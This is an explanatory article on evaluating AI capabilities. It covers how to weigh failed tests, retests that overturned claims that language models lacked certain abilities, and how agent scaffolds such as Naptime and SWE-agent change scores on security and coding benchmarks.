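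In an intermediate case, there is a 60% chance that the missing tool blocks every effort. If it doesn't, each effort has a 75% chance of detecting the ability. A single effort therefore still has a 30% chance of detecting the ability if the system has it. Three failures now lower the probability that the system has the ability to 0.38, and further efforts with the same flaw could never lower it below 0.375. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

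| Evidence | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed effort, 30% chance of detection | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Three such failures, with the tool possibly blocking all | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Three such failures, independent | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| One failed effort, 90% chance of detection | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

A dozen prompts that one team writes in an afternoon probably belong nearer the second row than the third. The right-hand column might suit a model whose predecessor could already do the task. In that column, even failing a good test leaves the probability that the model has the ability at almost one half, so it would be sensible to check the test before announcing that the ability has gone.

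Evaluators can't avoid choosing a starting point by picking a neutral one, because different "neutral" choices give different results. For the model that failed all twenty attempts, if evaluators begin by treating every success rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the figure is 9.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such choices can lead to conflicting advice, and argues that analysts should use all the information they have: "It is better to be candid than conservative." The paper adds that upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, an evaluator who enters 14% as this model's success rate is assuming nearly three successes in twenty attempts, although the model had none.

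The chance of detection is harder to know than any other number in these calculations. Evaluators can estimate it by testing the method on a system known to have the ability. Even without a good estimate, a failure can be a useful reason to look further. Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even though they didn't strongly expect to find any. He defends the practice because it gives them a way to investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions surrounding the main one. For a failed AI test, these include the assumptions that the instructions were clear, the tools worked and the token budget was sufficient. If a task requires a code tool that crashed in every run, the test had almost no chance of detecting the ability, and the evaluators should go back to roughly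 the probability they started with.

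## Which claims of inability fell when the same model was asked differently?

The most direct evidence that a badly phrased question can hide an ability comes from retesting a model with the same weights and changing only the prompt, the sampling or the answer format. Such retests have weakened several well-known claims of inability. Usually they refuted the broad claim, but a narrower claim about particular prompts and answer formats still held.

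### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

In 2020 Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, put a series of questions to GPT-3 and published the results as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so he began with a prompt that OpenAI suggested, which consisted of five factual questions with their answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia, but when asked nonsense questions it answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker wrote that it didn't quite know how to object to a nonsensical question, or how to say "I don't know". He also warned that its behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and noted that his own prompt contained no examples of nonsense.

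Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a prompt that described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested this approach on more questions, with more examples in the prompt and the temperature set to zero. GPT-3 correctly labelled 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also ask seriously.

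A model that ignored the questions' content would almost never produce that split, so GPT-3 had some ability to recognise nonsense. But the score for sensible questions slightly overstates its ability. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" The tester noticed that both examples beginning with "How" in the prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the corrected answer. The tester also rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight versions, none of which count towards the 36. One was "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled an example about rocks learning to play piano.

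The argument resumed in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3's answers to absurd questions showed it lacked understanding. A forum member called rictic answered him with a shorter version of the "yo be real" prompt. Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. To check, Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a permitted reply and gave an example of each kind. GPT-3 then labeled as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven answers it attempted, five were right. Davis judged it better than chance, on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

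Comments on rictic's post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, record similar mistakes. In one session GPT-3 said it was nonsense to ask about the size of the childhood home of Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American writer. Gwern reran that session's questions with a setting that generates twenty answers and returns the one the model rates most probable, which removed most of the errors. GPT-3 now replied that there was no record of the house's size, and it handled most of the other unanswerable questions in the same way. But it also said it was nonsense to ask whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a question it had answered correctly before, and it invented names for President Harding's great-grandparents.

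Another commenter objected that the new prompt makes the task easier by warning that some questions will be nonsense. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, and one in three is after the warning, then a reader who wants to be 80% sure that a question is nonsense needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 in the first case but only 8 in the second. Crude cues, such as words that rarely occur together, might provide a factor of 8. The rejected questions about pianos and rainbows suggest that GPT-3 was relying at least partly on such cues. Lacker's result therefore still accurately describes what GPT-3 did without a warning. The stronger claim, that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense under any prompt, was wrong, though nobody in this dispute found a prompt that made it dependable.

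The 2022 tests may not count as retests of the same weights. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned on data from about 40 contractors, and reports retrying questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January to see whether the contractors had fixed them. Some of the commenters on rictic's post were using text-davinci-002, a later model than Lacker's. Davis calls the model he tested simply GPT-3. The 2022 results, whether errors or successes, therefore don't show exactly what Cammarata's prompt could do in 2020.

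### Asking for the steps

Researchers often credited language models' success at reasoning problems to the worked examples in the prompt. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" before each answer. With this one prompt for every task, the same models scored significantly higher than they did with plain prompting on arithmetic, on symbolic tasks such as following coin flips, and on logic problems about dates and shuffled objects. Their poor scores with plain prompting therefore had not shown that they needed examples to reason.

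This might work because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a one-word answer leaves little room for intermediate results. When the model writes out the steps, it does more calculation and can refer back to what it has written. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* argued in 2020 that GPT-3 almost certainly could not solve problems requiring deep symbolic recursion, because it performs a set number of matrix multiplications and cannot go back and repeat some of them. That argument is reasonable for a single token but much weaker for a long answer.

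The answer format mattered in Lacker's test too. GPT-3 made a mistake when he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, but it correctly wrote a line of Ruby code that reverses any list. Whether that counts as being able to reverse a list depends on how the task is described. The same question came up five years later in a much larger dispute.

### Nested grammar

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys", with one subject-verb pair nested inside the other. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models match each verb to its subject in such sentences. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, which is a Transformer like most current language models, and the test was whether they gave the correct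 verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made few errors on the inner verb. With them, all the models did worse than chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. People in an earlier experiment had found such sentences hard but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that Transformers fell short in recursive processing, the ability to handle a structure nested inside another of the same kind.

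Andrew Lampinen then retested the claim with examples in the prompt. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, the results suggest that Transformer models can handle complex nested sentences as well as humans after seeing a few examples. The review adds that humans may also need some practice at the task to do well on the hardest sentences. Comparing practised people with models given no examples is therefore unfair to the models. The retest undermines the claim about Transformers in general, but does not show that the four GPT-2 models would have passed with better prompts.

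Another dispute about grammar was about the distinction between competence and performance. Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. They reported that the models tended to say yes and failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that the question tests more than grammar, because the model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. Many people speak a language fluently without being able to state the rules they follow.

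Hu and colleagues paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version nearly every time, except for clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, where humans were also below chance, at 47.1%. For two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, the differences in probability also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

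Part of the original failure remained. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact prompt the human participants had seen, davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, although the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the humans. So davinci2 and davinci3 had learned much of the grammar but could not reliably answer questions about it in that format. Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared prompting with direct probability measurements on the same sentences in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For the prompted test, they asked whether each was "a good sentence of English" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

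Dentella and colleagues attributed the human participants' mistakes to performance factors but the models' mistakes to lack of knowledge. It would be just as wrong to attribute every model failure to performance factors, since then no test could show that a model lacks a competence. Researchers can avoid both errors by deciding before the test which measurement will count as evidence of competence, and applying it to both people and models.

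### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that newspapers covered, tested large reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. Large reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.

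Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, taking 25 samples per puzzle size. They allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens and required the models to list every move without using tools. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt made no real difference. They suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

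Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test for the models' failures. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, which was later corrected. Its strongest point is that River Crossing is mathematically impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original experiment counted every failure to solve these cases against the models.

Lawsen also argued that the full list of moves could be too long to write. The lengths below use his estimate of ten tokens per move.

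| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens for the list | Within 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

An earlier draft assumed that the models had to repeat the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. After commenters pointed out that the models don't do this, Lawsen recalculated and accepted that most models had collapsed well before the limit. He then argued that they had stopped early by choice, quoting one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain why, as Shojaee and colleagues report, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

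Errors could also build up over a long answer, which would look like a collapse even if the model followed the right method throughout. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time has about an 8% chance of writing the eight-disk list without a mistake, and almost no chance with the ten-disk list. But at a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, and Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

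Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to see whether random sampling caused the errors. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The difference was far larger on Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, where the model collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero and at 30 with ordinary sampling. A tester who had used only temperature zero would have badly underestimated the model on that puzzle.

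In his retest, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested, and three models that Apple had not tested did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so letting a model use code does not show whether it can carry out the steps itself. They are right that reciting a well-known program is weak evidence of reasoning, but the program does show that a model can state the method even when it fails to list the moves, which is a reason not to read the collapse as a lack of understanding.

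The revised paper drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It still reports that models' accuracy begins to collapse at seven or eight disks, and that they mostly fail River Crossing starting at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each configuration. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, so the length of the full move list no longer mattered. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks, often moving back and forth without breaking a rule. On River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had little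 trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, the most pairs that can cross in a boat that size.

Gemini's results are evidence against extending the River Crossing failure to reasoning models in general, but they can't show that Claude or DeepSeek would have solved the puzzle, because those models have different weights. The Hanoi failure was more robust. It persisted when the prompt contained the algorithm, when the temperature was zero and when the models were asked for a few moves at a time, and it disappeared only when a program counted as an answer. Shojaee and colleagues had good evidence that these models couldn't reliably write out long Hanoi solutions without tools, but much weaker evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

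### How much of a success belongs to the prompt?

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) agrees in *larger language models may disappoint you* that prompts can hide what a model knows, but is sceptical of what people conclude when a better prompt succeeds. The post is an unfinished draft, and nost no longer agreed with all of it when it was published. The argument starts from GPT-3's training, which rewarded guessing how a text would continue, including texts by ignorant or confused people. A wrong answer may therefore be a good guess about what such a writer would put next.

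Nost describes experiments by another blogger, janus, who tried to reproduce GPT-3's translation scores. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 often didn't attempt a translation, and produced a blank line or another French phrase instead. Examples helped mainly by making clear that the user wanted a translation. The average score without examples was low because it combined good translations with outputs that weren't attempts to translate.

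But every prompt that a person improves contains some of that person's knowledge, and nost argues that the test then measures the human and the machine together. On the hard-drive question, for example, the tester had to notice that the prompt had linked "How" with nonsense, and then repair the prompt. Nost accepts that if one prompt works on every variation of a task, the model must really be able to do it. GPT-3's ability to spot nonsense didn't meet that standard, since it disappeared when the sensible questions resembled the nonsense examples.

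Nost also compares what test scores mean for students and language models. A student who gets half of a mathematics exam right has probably learned half of the material. A language model with the same score might be able to do every problem but fail when asked to "solve for X" instead of "find X". Such a model can do the problems but can't be relied on to do them.

This is a strong objection to crediting the network alone with the skill, or to expecting the skill in a product whose users won't experiment with prompts. It matters much less for misuse, because someone trying to misuse a model can experiment too.

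### Which reversals get noticed?

These disputes became well known because somebody disagreed and tested again, so we can't use them to estimate how often inability claims turn out to be wrong. Suppose researchers carefully retest 100 such claims, and 20 fail. If they publish 90% of the reversals but only 10% of the confirmations, readers will see 18 reversals and 8 confirmations. Reversals then make up 69% of the published retests, although only 20% of the claims were wrong.

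Reports of success can also mislead. The opening post of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how easily people fool themselves when they can undo, retry and trim a system's output, then share the interesting results and leave out the boring failures. Gwern replied that critics like to share bad samples even more, and complained that well-known magazines kept citing Lacker's post as proof that GPT-3 was stupid.

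Claims of inability are sometimes repeated even after a reversal. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a paper on nested sentences, still summarises earlier work as showing that "even strong Transformers fail at long-range dependencies". That summary leaves out the later finding, in the dispute over nested grammar, that a few examples in the prompt changed the result.

Several of the studies above report changes that didn't help, such as Apple's addition of the algorithm to the prompt and the two copies of Gemini that took turns. These results are useful, but they come from papers that were already part of a dispute. For a proper count of the claims that fell, testers would need to fix a list of inability claims before retesting any of them, spend the same effort on each, and publish every result. They would also need access to the original weights. Anyone can still run GPT-2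 because its weights are public, but retesting a model that only its developer can run depends on the developer keeping the old version available.

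## How far do agent scaffolds raise scores on cyber and software tests?

Unlike a better prompt alone, a scaffold lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. In 2024, scaffolds raised several near-zero scores to good ones with no change to the models' weights. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from an average score of 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on one set of security tests. The choice of scaffold matters much less when all the options already do the basics well. In comparisons published in 2026, swapping one general-purpose scaffold for another usually changed overall scores on coding tests by less than ten percentage points, although the effect on hard tasks was sometimes larger.

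### What a scaffold adds

At its simplest, a scaffold is a program that runs a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of permitted actions, such as running a command or opening a file. The model replies with an action, and the scaffold carries it out on an isolated computer and adds the output to the next prompt. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Researchers call a model in such a loop an agent.

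Letting the model run commands is probably the most important addition, because it can then look things up instead of guessing. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,034 questions that they had to answer by writing a database query. GPT-4 answered 9.1% correctly with a single try, and 73.7% when it could run up to ten queries and see each result. The questions did not list the database's tables and columns, so with a single try GPT-4 had to guess their names. The multi-query test also gave GPT-4 a less realistic advantage, because it stopped as soon as a query was correct and GPT-4 never had to judge whether it had finished.

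Feedback also lets an agent fix mistakes that would be final in a one-shot answer. If it makes a typing error, it sees the error message and can correct the line. How well it recovers depends on its tools, as Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent*. They designed a scaffold for a model instead of a human programmer, ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 real software faults in SWE-bench Lite, and changed one feature of the scaffold at a time.

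| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor accepts edits with syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No editor, only ordinary shell commands | 10.3% |
| No search tool | 15.7% |
| Search tool shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Agent sees its full history | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

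The editor matters because one failed edit tends to lead to more. In 51.7% of runs on the full SWE-bench set, the agent made at least one edit that failed a syntax check. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but a 57.2% chance after one failed edit. SWE-agent's editor therefore rejects a faulty edit, shows the model the error, and leaves the file as it was.

The file viewer and the history both control how much text the model has to process. Irrelevant text takes up a model's limited input and can distract the model, whereas people can skim past it. A language model keeps nothing from earlier calls, so the scaffold has to resend whatever the model needs from them. SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and cuts older ones to a single line.

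A badly designed tool can be worse than none. GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer tasks with the search tool that showed one result at a time, which imitated how people search in a text editor, than with no search tool. It tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget. These are single runs on 300 tasks, so a gap of three points is only nine tasks, and the smallest differences in the table could be chance.

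Some scaffolds ask the model to plan its steps before acting, while others build the plan into the program. Agentless, for example, always takes the model through finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), it achieves competitive results without an open-ended loop.

Extra instructions do not always help. In the database tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.7% with ReAct, a method in which the model writes down a thought before each action. On tasks in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, ReAct lowered the rate from 46.5% to 20.5%. This may be partly because the ReAct agent had to decide when to stop.

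A scaffold can restart a failed task from scratch, which can help a model that has several approaches available but tends to stick with the first one it tries.

### Naptime and Meta's security tests

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (set of tests) that includes finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input that would trigger the error. It could not run anything or write out its reasoning. None of the models did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

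Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format was unrealistically hard because human researchers form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations and a debugger for inspecting a program as it runs. A fourth tool let the model report success, which the scaffold checked automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

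Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per problem, which separates the effect of the tools from the effect of retries. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
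| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Retries alone helped little. All the successes with the original prompt were partial solutions worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they made. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher with one Naptime attempt than with 20 attempts using the original prompt.

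Even with the scaffold, scores depended on the prompt. Naptime's prompt, like Meta's, did not tell the model that it had to exploit a memory error to solve the task. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The first score had greatly understated what Flash could do with the tools.

On Meta's harder tests, called advanced memory corruption, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but Naptime accounted for only part of that gain. Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more reliably, which raised scores even with the original prompt. They then found that some problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that solution removed and the detection software in both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. For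 a single attempt, its score rose only from 0.26 to 0.32 with Naptime, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

Naptime's results refuted the claim that these models could hardly do such exercises, but not Meta's broader conclusion about disruption. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Willison (2024) reported that later that year, Google's successor project, Big Sleep, used a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program.

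### Hacking exercises for high-school students

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 security puzzles from picoCTF, a training site for high-school students. The system solves each one by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Published scores climbed quickly, though they come from different models and different numbers of tasks. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 in the first study, and Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools, reached 72 of 100 in September 2024. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%, using well-known methods.

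Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research left out 15 tasks, mainly because those tasks relied on web pages that were no longer available. If their agent had failed all 15, it would have scored 81 of 100, nine points above EnIGMA. If all of EnIGMA's successes were among the other 85 tasks, EnIGMA would have scored 85% on those. Either way, the lead is about ten points, compared with a gap of 23 between the two headline figures.

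A comparison within the study is better evidence. With the original scaffold, which allowed ten actions and cut each output to 500 characters, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. Turtayev and colleagues then installed software that the model had tried to use, allowed longer outputs, raised the limit to 30 turns, and had the model write its thoughts and a plan. Their best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview to write the plan and GPT-4o for everything else, solved 81 tasks. When GPT-4o wrote the plan too, the agent solved 79 with five attempts at each, so o1-preview accounted for only two of the 81.

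Removing any one improvement lowered the score only slightly. It fell from 81 to 78 without planning, and also to 78 without the extra software. The largest loss from a change to the scaffold was eight tasks, which came from returning to the original way of reading commands out of the model's replies. All these losses add up to far less than the gain from 43 to 81, probably because the improvements partly substitute for each other. For example, an agent without the right program installed may have enough turns to write its own.

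The 95% may overstate the agent's ability for two reasons. Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent using its results on the same tasks, so it would probably score lower on new ones. GPT models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, perhaps because the puzzles were easy. But on another task, an agent used a web address from a different puzzle, a possible sign of recall. Even if the agent had recalled all nine, at least 72 successes would remain.

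The study shows that 26 of 85 was far too low a score for GPT-4o, but it didn't test Gemini 1.0, so it can't show that DeepMind's 29% was too low for that model.

### SWE-bench before and after agents

In the first systems tested on SWE-bench, a search program picked the files that best matched the bug report, and the model wrote a repair in one go, without interacting with the software. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite tasks this way. It solved 11.00% with an ordinary command line and a worked example, and 18.00% with SWE-agent. About half of the gain came from being able to run commands, and the rest came from SWE-agent's better tools. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.67.

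Yang and colleagues put SWE-agent's lead over the plain command line at 10.7 points. That figure matches a comparison with the command-line version that had no worked example, which solved 7.33% of tasks. The lead was seven points over the version that included a worked example. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

SWE-bench, InterCode-CTF and the buffer overflow tests are now mostly too easy to measure the best systems. GPT-4 Turbo reached the maximum score on the buffer overflow tests in 2024, and Turtayev and colleagues called InterCode-CTF saturated that December. The strongest systems later saturated SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, and researchers could no longer rule out that models had seen its older problems in training. Its successor is also nearly saturated. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues,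 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version.

### The model's share and the scaffold's share

The difference between a 2023 score and a 2026 score reflects changes in models, scaffolds and tests. The comparisons above that keep the model fixed show that a scaffold alone can produce a large gain. But a total gain can't always be divided between the model and the scaffold, because the gain from each can depend on the other.

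In single attempts at Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original prompt scored 0.01. A better model alone raised the score by 0.01, a better scaffold alone raised it by 0.03, and both together raised it by 0.70. Almost all of the gain came from the combination, so crediting it to either one would be misleading. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complicated environment, because it has to make a long chain of tool calls correctly. Some models in the InterCode database tests also gained little from ten turns. The same loop raised GPT-4's score from 9.1% to 73.7% but raised that of Google's text-bison-001 only from 11.5% to 12.9%.

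An evaluator using only Meta's original prompt would have seen almost no difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and missed a large increase in what people could do with the newer model. Testing every model with the same weak scaffold can hide improvement from one model to the next, as well as what each model can do.

A weak scaffold can also rank models in the wrong order. On the full SWE-bench set with file retrieval, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%. With SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46%. In the original InterCode-CTF scaffold, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks in one attempt, while the newer GPT-4o solved 26.

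Some leaderboards run every model in the same scaffold to make comparisons between models fairer. The "Bash Only" section of the official SWE-bench site, for example, uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop with no special tools. Each score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the research group upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, retested key models, and saw their scores improve significantly.

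### Comparisons between modern scaffolds

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per attempt.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
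| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

A given model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Most of these differences could easily be chance, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out larger ones. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer successes than its pass rates imply, for example 17 instead of 19 for Goose with MiniMax. Using those counts, the largest gap would be 10 points.

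The scaffolds differed far more in token use than in success. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. Vats and Golev acknowledge that some of that difference may come from how the programs count tokens. Goose's totals work out to fewer than 1,000 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low for a program that normally has to resend a growing conversation to the model each turn. Still, a large real difference would matter to an evaluator, because with a fixed token budget the scaffold that uses more tokens would run out sooner and fail more often.

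The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped when it got stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or reached its turn limit, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. An attempt that ran out of time is weaker evidence of inability than a wrong answer from an agent that had time to finish.

Dan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Between each model's best and worst scaffold, scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

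These percentages are small partly because the test is easy. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The choice of scaffold mattered more for Inkling on the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues class as hard. It solved 32 of them (63%) in OpenCode and 21 (41%) in a scaffold called Pi. If the pass mark were 50%, an evaluator who used OpenCode would say that Inkling can do these tasks, and one who used Pi would say that it can't.

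No single scaffold is best on every test, so an evaluator who wants a model's maximum score can't use the same one for all tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored highest with OpenCode, though only slightly higher than with mini-SWE-agent. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, Kimi K3 scored lowest with OpenCode, and every model in the comparison scored highest with Claude Code.

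On research tasks, *ResearchGym* (2026) reports similar overall performance and bottlenecks for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and for Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with GPT-5.2-Codex. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, a weaker scaffold could have cancelled out a stronger model. *ResearchGym* also stresses that such comparisons mean little unless prompts, budgets and web access are the same.

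### METR's tests of commercial scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes about half the time. Critics have suspected that METR's estimates are too low because it uses general-purpose scaffolds, while companies have put a lot of work into scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says there is a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere.

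METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

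METR also checked whether its tests had underrated the commercial products. It read transcripts of tasks on which they did unusually badly, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its preliminary time horizon. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

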